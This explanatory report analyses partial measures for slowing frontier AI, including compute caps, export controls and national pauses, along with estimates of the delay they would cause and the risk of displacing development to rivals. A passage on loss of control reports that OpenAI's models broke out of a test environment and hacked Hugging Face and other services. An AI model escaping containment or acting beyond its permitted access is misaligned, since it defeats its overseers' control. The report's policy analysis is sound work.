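# Slowing frontier AI when a global halt is politically out of reach

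## What are second-best slowdown measures, and why consider them?

Second-best slowdown measures are policies that would slow the development of the most capable AI systems without stopping it everywhere. They include a pause in one country, a cap on computing power among allied states, export controls on AI chips, limits on new data centers, restrictions on selling or using finished models, licensing of developers, and legal liability for harm. People who consider these measures usually believe that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that a worldwide stop would be safest. They turn to lesser measures because they doubt that governments will agree to one soon.

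Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A global halt is an enforced worldwide stop to developing more capable frontier AI. A partial measure is any restraint that does not cover every country, company and input. Some partial measures are moratoriums, which are usually temporary legal bans on a specific activity, such as training large models or building data centers. Others aim at pacing, which means controlling how fast capability rises without necessarily stopping it.

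### What a global halt would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction, has published a detailed plan for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to block AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades.

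The draft first restricts compute, meaning chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. Developers need compute for training, which builds or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for customers or inside the company. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies. Under the draft, states would ban every training run above 10^24 operations and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. At least one existing model exceeds the upper threshold, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train. To enforce the ban, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors physical access to the sites that house them. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would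 have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Controlling chips would not be enough, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would match, after three years, what takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations at the start. A run at the lower threshold would match the original capability of a run at the banned scale after a little more than four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into stronger general-purpose AI, which perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services would help to enforce these restrictions. The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside, and could go on to disrupt their projects.

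Scher and colleagues reject anything less than a global halt because anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would likely hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

These figures are rough. Scher and colleagues cite a comparison of countries by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Such comparisons measure the lead, which is how many months the follower's best systems trail the leader's while both keep working. The argument depends on the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The two can differ because followers copy part of a leader's progress through distillation (training a model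 on the outputs of a stronger one), and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy.

### Why a halt is out of reach for now

The MIRI team conceded in 2025 that the political will for its agreement did not exist. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But he added that AI has "some bad elements", and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi Jinping want regulations.

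So far, the administration has accepted self-regulation at home. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). A company could violate the accord to move faster without breaking the law.

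After a summit in September, the US and China announced two channels of communication: a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a separate line for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which differ little beyond the American preference for the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's work as sharing testing methods and setting up the alert channel.

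Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. None of these understandings limits training or research. In remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also argued that American companies must keep their technological lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view has a reason to refuse a halt even if it takes the risks seriously.

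The largest change since October is in Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173, and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party has not adopted these proposals. Its leaders have promised investigations but disagree over whether to create a special committee on AI. A new bipartisan House caucus wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

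The new majorities are also not enough to bring about a halt. Overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. A treaty needs a willing president and two-thirds of the Senate. Trump has two years left in office, so American participation in a global halt before 2029 depends on his changing his mind. Narrower steps are easier. Congress can attach provisions to bills that the president wants to sign, as members of both parties are trying to do with chip export rules in the annual defense bill. State governments can act without him, and Democrats took full control of six more of them in November.

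### Which inputs the partial measures restrict

Frontier AI depends on compute, algorithms, researchers and money. A partial measure slows development by making at least one of them scarcer, more expensive or slower to use.

| Input | What it contributes | Measures that restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Larger training runs, more experiments, more inference | Caps among allied states, chip export controls, limits on data centers and their power supply |
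| Algorithms | More capability from the same compute | Limits on research or publication, barriers to distillation |
| Researchers | New methods, and the skill to make large training runs work | Collective refusal to do certain work, transfers to other projects |
| Money | Chips, electricity and salaries | Limits on deployment, which cut revenue, and liability, which raises expected costs |

A national pause, or a milder domestic pacing rule, applies to all four inputs but only inside one country. Licensing delays a developer by making it wait for permission before it proceeds.

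Each measure is meant to cause delay, which is the number of months by which it postpones a specified capability compared with what would have happened without it. The capability has to be specified because a measure can postpone one milestone without affecting another. A useful milestone is the Automated Coder, which is what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls an AI that fully automates software engineering.

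Two effects can shorten the delay a slowdown measure achieves. Displacement occurs when the measure moves development to another place, company or method instead of preventing it. Overhang is compute or methods that build up during a restraint and allow faster progress once it ends.

### The theory of the second best

The phrase "second best" comes from economics. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved, contrary to common sense, that when one of the conditions for the best possible outcome cannot hold, a government does not always do best by satisfying as many of the remaining conditions as it can.

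Suppose that a planner wants to maximize welfare F, which depends on quantities x₁ to xₙ, within a limit on what the economy can produce, written Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. With Fᵢ and Φᵢ for the effect of a small change in xᵢ, the best outcome requires, for every good i,

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Φᵢ / Φₙ.

In words, the value of one good relative to another must equal its relative cost. Now suppose something prevents good 1 from meeting this rule, so that F₁ / Fₙ = k · Φ₁ / Φₙ with k different from 1. The planner must treat this equation as a second constraint, which adds terms to the conditions for the other goods. Those terms depend on how a change in each good alters the distortion in good 1, and general theory does not determine their signs. The original rule is therefore usually wrong for the other goods too, and an economy that meets more of the original conditions may be worse off than one that meets fewer.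 The original rule can still hold among goods that do not interact with the distorted one.

A polluting monopoly is a standard illustration. The monopolist restricts output to keep prices high, which harms buyers but also limits pollution. If the government cannot tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do more harm than good.

A successful halt to AI development would have to cover all countries and all important inputs. If some countries are left out, a strict stop for the most careful companies could let less careful ones take the lead. If only compute is capped, researchers could still stockpile better methods. This is an analogy, since there is no agreed function for measuring how safe a path of AI development is. It also doesn't show that partial measures are, as a rule, useless or harmful. But for each measure, we should still ask how the countries and companies it leaves out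 will respond, and how the use of uncovered inputs will change.

### Hold out, take what is available, or do not slow down

People who hold out for a full halt argue mainly that a short delay would not change the outcome. Scher and colleagues think alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is too hard to count on solving within a few years. They also want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict at what scale of training a dangerous capability will appear. A prohibition has sizeable public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatures on an open letter calling for one from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. But even the MIRI team accepts some smaller steps. It proposes reaching its treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and grants that a pause of about five years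 might reduce risk substantially.

Much of the case for taking partial delay where possible comes from *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without discussion. She defined slowing to include a general fall in speed, a shift of effort toward less dangerous work, and a halt to particular categories of work until they were shown to be safe. She claimed only that the first guess about whether to try should be a strong "probably". She argued that real obstacles and incentives are finite, but that people often treat any force above zero as unlimited and so dismiss a regulation as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project.

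Grace also disputed that technology advances wherever there is money in it. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, despite having no explicit agreement among them, and China imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies. These cases show that restraint happens, sometimes without a treaty. They are weaker evidence about a technology that two rival governments see as a strategic advantage. Weapons are the nearest parallel on her list, but Grace wondered whether states had held back from those because they were not useful.

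By 2026 many people inside the AI companies wanted at least the means to slow down. In the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees signed, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

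*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares AI labs' difficulty to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither pressed on. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed starting with outside evaluators working inside the companies, then coordinating the pace across the industry, and finally seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Evaluators can supply information that a later slowdown would depend on, but their presence does not itself delay anything.

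Some opponents of slowing down accept that AI is dangerous but fear the race to build it more. Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's version of this worry, that pressure from safety advocates will mostly slow the more careful American companies, so more reckless developers will build advanced AI first. Others argue that steady, rapid progress would be smoother for society than restraint followed by a jump, or that safety research is most productive on systems close to the dangerous level. Still others prioritize the benefits of advanced AI, including its help against other threats to humanity.

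Much of the disagreement depends on facts about particular measures. The racing objection is stronger the more restraint shifts development to less careful developers, and weaker if followers depend on the leader's chips and models. People also disagree about how much a few months' delay would help. Six months will rarely decide the outcome if alignment needs decades of research, but could matter a good deal if the most useful safety work is testing and repairing existing models and developers spend the time doing it.

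## How can the months of delay from a partial measure be estimated?

Nobody can observe a measure's delay directly, because the world without the measure never happens. Forecasters have to compare two projections, one with the restraint and one without it. The simplest method has four steps:

1. Choose a capability milestone, such as the Automated Coder.
2. Identify the input that the measure cuts, and the size of the cut compared with what developers would otherwise have had.
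3. Convert the cut into lost progress.
4. Divide the lost progress by the normal rate of progress.

### A worked example

Researchers use effective compute as a common unit for lost compute and lost ideas. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. A company raises its effective compute tenfold if it trains with ten times as many operations, or if it finds a method that needs only a tenth as many for the same result. Growth is easier to count in powers of ten, because the exponents add when successive growth factors multiply. Fivefold growth is 0.70 powers of ten, because 10^0.70 is about 5, and threefold growth is 0.48.

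Write c for the yearly growth of training compute and a for yearly algorithmic progress, both in powers of ten. If a measure removes a fraction f of compute growth for T years, then

delay in years = f · c · T / (c + a).

Suppose that compute normally grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Together they advance progress by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 powers of ten a year. If a cap halves the exponent of compute growth for two years, compute grows about 2.2x a year, and developers end up with 5 times their original compute instead of 25 times. That shortfall is 0.70 powers of ten. Dividing it by 1.18 gives a delay of 0.59 years, or about seven months. If algorithms instead improve 6x a year (0.78), the same cap delays progress by a little under six months, because developers make up for the missing compute sooner.

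The seven months apply to milestones that developers reach after the two years end. A milestone due after one year slips by only about five months, since the cap has had less time to work. If the cap stays in force beyond two years, the delay keeps growing, and a milestone due in four years slips by about 20 months. The formula assumes that growth returns to its old rate when the restraint ends, without the burst that an overhang could cause.

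Even a complete two-year stop to compute growth would delay later milestones by only 14 months in this example, because methods would keep improving. The calculation is slightly different for a rule that immediately cuts the permitted size of training runs. A tenfold cut removes one power of ten, which amounts to a delay of about ten months.

### Replacing the rates with current estimates

Training compute is the better-measured term. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, still put compute growth at 5x a year in November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Moving within that interval changes the estimated delay by only a few weeks.

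The rate of algorithmic progress is far less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of around 3x to 4x, one of them a guess by Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate of these, with the compute needed for a given capability halving every two months. The table applies these rates to two restraints, assuming that compute normally grows 5x a year.

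| Algorithmic progress per year | Origin of the figure | Delay if compute growth halves for two years | Delay if compute growth stops for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of Ho's interval | 8.4 months | 16.8 months |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 months | 14.3 months |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |
| 10x | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 4.9 months | 9.9 months |
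| 60x | MIRI | 3.4 months | 6.8 months |

With Ho's best guess, the halving adds about five months of delay instead of seven. MIRI's 60x rate is probably too high for this purpose, though it may be right for developers following the leader. It comes from tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a capability level, so it reflects how little compute later developers need to reproduce an existing capability. Distillation helps them do that, but it doesn't help a leader reach a level that nobody has reached.

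All these estimates rest on limited data, because companies seldom publish how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. In an extreme case given by Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that fivefold gain in a month implies a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, in a year.

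The normal rate of progress can also change. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. A measure that set developers back 7 points would delay them by 14 months at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one.

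### Algorithmic research needs compute too

The sum treats compute and algorithms as separate, but researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips. A measure that also cuts experiments therefore slows both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this link. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organization METR. A 50% time horizon of one hour means that an AI system succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Their model has two equations:

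Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Both inputs to the time horizon, C and A, therefore depend on compute, and if all research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

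In the worked example, halving compute growth for two years would then delay progress by a year instead of seven months. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, progress falls by about 45% instead of 50%, which would make the delay about 11 months. These longer delays apply only to measures that restrict experiments as well as big training runs. A threshold on individual runs doesn't restrict most experiments, so the simple sum fits it better.

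Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption that capability rises with compute at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which uses one set of algorithms across several model sizes. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon within these families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers used their compute. They do not consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families.

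*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. According to Ho's account of the experiments, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If more gains are like this, a cap on training size also reduces the benefit of methods that researchers already have. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

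In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, however, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would still have permitted about half of them. Nine needed almost no training runs, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that some advances do not depend on compute, so models would keep improving even if the world's total stock of compute stopped growing.

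Barnett's counts leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything closed companies don't publish, so they may understate how much a compute cap would slow algorithmic progress. Ho cites a researcher on GPT-4.5 who said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. However, researchers under a cap would also find ways to use less compute, which would reduce the slowdown. The compute behind a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5x a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take 10^24 operations. A cap at that level could slow algorithmic progress more in future than it would have in the past.

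The delay from a broad cut in research compute therefore probably lies between the simple sum and the proportional model. For two years at half the normal growth, that range is five months to a year, not counting any response by companies.

### How companies can recover part of the loss

A company that cannot buy more chips can shift the ones it has from experiments to final training runs. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of a company's research compute, though this figure rests mostly on one estimate for one company in one year. If it is right, a company could raise the share to half and train a model five times as large, which would cancel the entire 0.70 lost in the worked example. The company could do this only once, and it would then run fewer experiments, so its algorithms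 would improve more slowly.

A company could also take chips away from inference, but it would then serve fewer customers. A cap that covers research compute but exempts inference gives companies a reason to relabel research as inference. A regulator could compare their declarations with outside figures, such as those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), on how the largest developers divide their compute between research, training and inference.

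Advance notice of a rule can shorten the delay by giving companies a reason to grow faster before it starts. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states expecting a global ban might stockpile chips, and companies facing a national cap would have the same incentive. If the rule limits growth from whatever level a company has reached on the starting date, a company that brings forward three months of normal growth starts 0.17 orders of magnitude higher, which also raises every later ceiling. In the original example, this cuts the delay from seven months to a little over five.

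### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now help with the research that produces their successors, so the normal rate of progress may rise while a measure is in force. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Systems that can do month-long tasks would then arrive sooner.

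There are signs of such a change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding system, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Coding is only one part of research, though, and outsiders can see little of the rest. METR published an assessment of the research speedup at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Globaïa, the assessment is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

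The faster the normal rate of progress, the fewer months of delay a given loss of compute causes. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing research improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. In the usual model, this happens if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles efficiency, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent it, but still gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to five powers of ten of software progress in one year. At that speed, developers would make up for a loss of 0.70 in about six weeks.

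AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a measure that covered inference inside AI companies would limit how many of them could work at once, which a rule on training runs alone would not do. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes no intelligence explosion, so their estimates are valid only until one begins.

### The slowdown that would come anyway

Compute growth may slow even without a policy, which would leave a measure less growth to cut. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that investors will pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, wait to see whether it makes money, and then decide again, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Each round takes longer than the last because larger expansions require slower kinds of construction.

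| Scale of investment | What the developer must do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

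Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for it. In 2025, OpenAI's compute stock was worth over $15 billion and was growing about 2.2x a year. If that trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but they estimate that longer waits would delay it to about 2035. They acknowledge that the effect could be smaller. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

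The evidence since then is mixed. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from 6x in 2023. But Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Training runs have been growing faster than chip sales, and the leading companies cannot keep that up indefinitely. They have managed it partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of them, their growth will depend on total production. The companies have also been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027.

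The cap that holds compute growth to 2.2x a year delays progress by seven months over two years if growth would otherwise have been 5x a year. If growth would have fallen to 2.5x anyway, the cap removes only 0.10 of a power of ten, and the delay is little more than one month. In that case, an advocate who quotes the seven-month figure credits the policy with a slowdown that construction times and chip supply would have caused.

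### Published estimates of the delay

The most detailed published forecast also concerns a slowdown that no policy caused. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their model, AI systems that succeed at half of one-month tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that succeed at 80% of them arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delays are longer if returns to compute are diminishing. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay rises from two years to seven.

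These delays are much longer than those in the worked example because the slowdown never ends and algorithmic progress slows in step with compute growth. The estimates also assume that, with steady compute growth, time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025. If they doubled faster, developers would reach many milestones before compute growth falls, and the delays to those milestones would shrink or disappear.

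METR's paper on time horizons predicts that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and that extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It gives no figure for either effect.

A participant in an online forum discussion about pausing AI guessed that a strictly enforced compute threshold would slow development by something like 2x or 4x. The comment gives no calculation, but the guess can be checked with the formula. Once companies reach a fixed threshold, training runs stop growing and only algorithmic progress remains, so the rate of progress would fall from c + a to a. If compute grows 5x a year, a twofold slowdown corresponds to algorithmic progress of 5x a year, and a fourfold slowdown to about 1.7x. The guess is therefore reasonable if algorithms improve at the slower rates in the literature. At Ho's 10x a year, the slowdown is only 1.7-fold,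 unless the threshold also holds back research. Over two years, a twofold slowdown means a delay of 12 months, and a fourfold slowdown means 18 months.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* is less hopeful. Given the range of 3x to 60x a year, it concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research too, like those in MIRI's draft treaty. If the compute needed to train a given model falls 3x a year, a dangerous model that takes ten times the permitted compute today will fit under the threshold in about two years. At 10x it will fit in one year, and at 60x in under seven months. A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, but would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

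All of these estimates assume that the restraint covers everyone who could reach the milestone first. If it doesn't, the delay can't be longer than the time outsiders need to catch up, even if the estimated months add up to more.

### Later arrival and more time between milestones

A restraint can postpone every milestone by the same amount, or also lengthen the time between milestones. The value of a given number of months of delay can therefore depend on when the restraint applies.

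At the original rates of progress, two milestones that are 1.18 powers of ten apart are reached one year apart. If the two-year cap ends before developers reach the first, both arrive seven months late and the interval between them is still 12 months. If the cap applies throughout the interval, progress slows to 0.83 powers of ten a year and the interval lasts 17 months.

According to felipecalerof, the value of a delay depends on when it falls. Preparation is most productive during a critical window when AI systems are close to the dangerous level but have not reached it. A six-month pause well before this window only postpones it, and a burst of progress afterward could shorten it. A restraint that starts early and lasts until developers are through the window gives researchers more time with the most informative models. However, nobody knows exactly when the window falls, and more time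 inside it also gives thieves longer to steal a model.

Later arrival is also valuable because it gives legislatures time to pass laws, inspectors time to learn their work, and researchers time to work on alignment problems that do not require the newest models. But tests on nearly dangerous systems cannot start until such systems exist. An estimate for a particular measure should therefore give both the delay to the first milestone and the change in the time between that milestone and the next.

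## If one country or company slows down, does the frontier slow or only change hands?

If only one company or country slows down, rivals close behind may soon build whatever it would have built. This displacement objection has influential supporters. In July 2026, the day after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, White House technology adviser David Sacks warned that the United States could lose the AI race. He used the warning to argue for a hands-off approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

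### The objection, premise by premise

The objection depends on rivals being close behind, not slowing down themselves, and being less careful. If rivals were years behind, a leader could pause for years and still be ahead. If they slowed down too, the frontier would slow. If they were equally careful, their taking the lead would shorten the delay but would not in itself add danger.

*How to think about slowing AI*, an essay from an online debate about pausing AI, argues that a safety-conscious leading company that slows down alone and early would delay dangerous AI only slightly and then become irrelevant. Less careful companies would build the critical systems, and the company that slowed could no longer use its position to delay dangerous AI when delay matters most. The essay also opposes an immediate American moratorium. It favors strong American regulation, but warns that even this could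 do net harm if companies beyond its reach took over the frontier. That could happen if few allies joined, companies could move abroad, outsiders caught up quickly, or export controls failed to keep chips from them. It is also more likely if dangerous AI is still far off, because outsiders then have longer to catch up.

### How far behind are the followers?

Several groups have measured the US lead over China by the age of the American model that a new Chinese model matches. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index for this, while CAISI, the US government's testing center, uses its own set of tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Digital Watch reported an earlier CAISI result in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

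Other studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between countries. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent cyber comparison, from October.

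| Comparison | Source | How far the follower trails |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general capability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general capability | Digital Watch | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, general capability | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Open and closed models, general capability | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
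| Open and closed models, cyber, models to June 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by AISI's measure it has narrowed. AISI cautions against generalizing this result to other capabilities.

Most of these figures probably understate the lead. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's scores fit this pattern. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. American companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so outsiders cannot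 include them in comparisons.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the newest American models on harder work, although some observers concluded in July that America had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks China has caught up. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model performed significantly below the newest American ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind overall, and more likely six.

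The first premise is therefore largely right about China. Chinese developers are months behind, and if the US alone paused for several years, they would have time to take the lead.

### Would rivals keep going, and would they be less careful?

There is less evidence on whether China would slow down too. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow down, and nobody knows how doing so would change the balance between them. That describes how each government acts while the other is racing. China might respond differently to an American slowdown it could verify, either because its leaders also worry about the risks or because the pressure to keep up had eased. The AI Futures Project considers this possible but does not rely on it.

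American politicians could also keep citing the second premise however large the lead is. Amodei wrote in his essay on pacing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to believe that China is about to win, such as its electricity supply or stock of data, most of which have little to do with frontier capability. If she is right, a larger measured lead would not by itself make a slowdown politically easier.

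Tests of safeguards against misuse support the third premise. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

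Many people who want a slowdown worry more about losing control of AI systems than about misuse, and the best-known failure of control in 2026 was American. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The argument that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous is reasonable, but the American companies in that comparison have had serious accidents too.

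### What followers take from the leader

The main reply to the displacement objection is that slowing the leader also slows its followers, because they distill American models, read American research and may steal what American companies do not publish.

The gap in computing power suggests that this help matters. The US has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, yet Chinese models trail by about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

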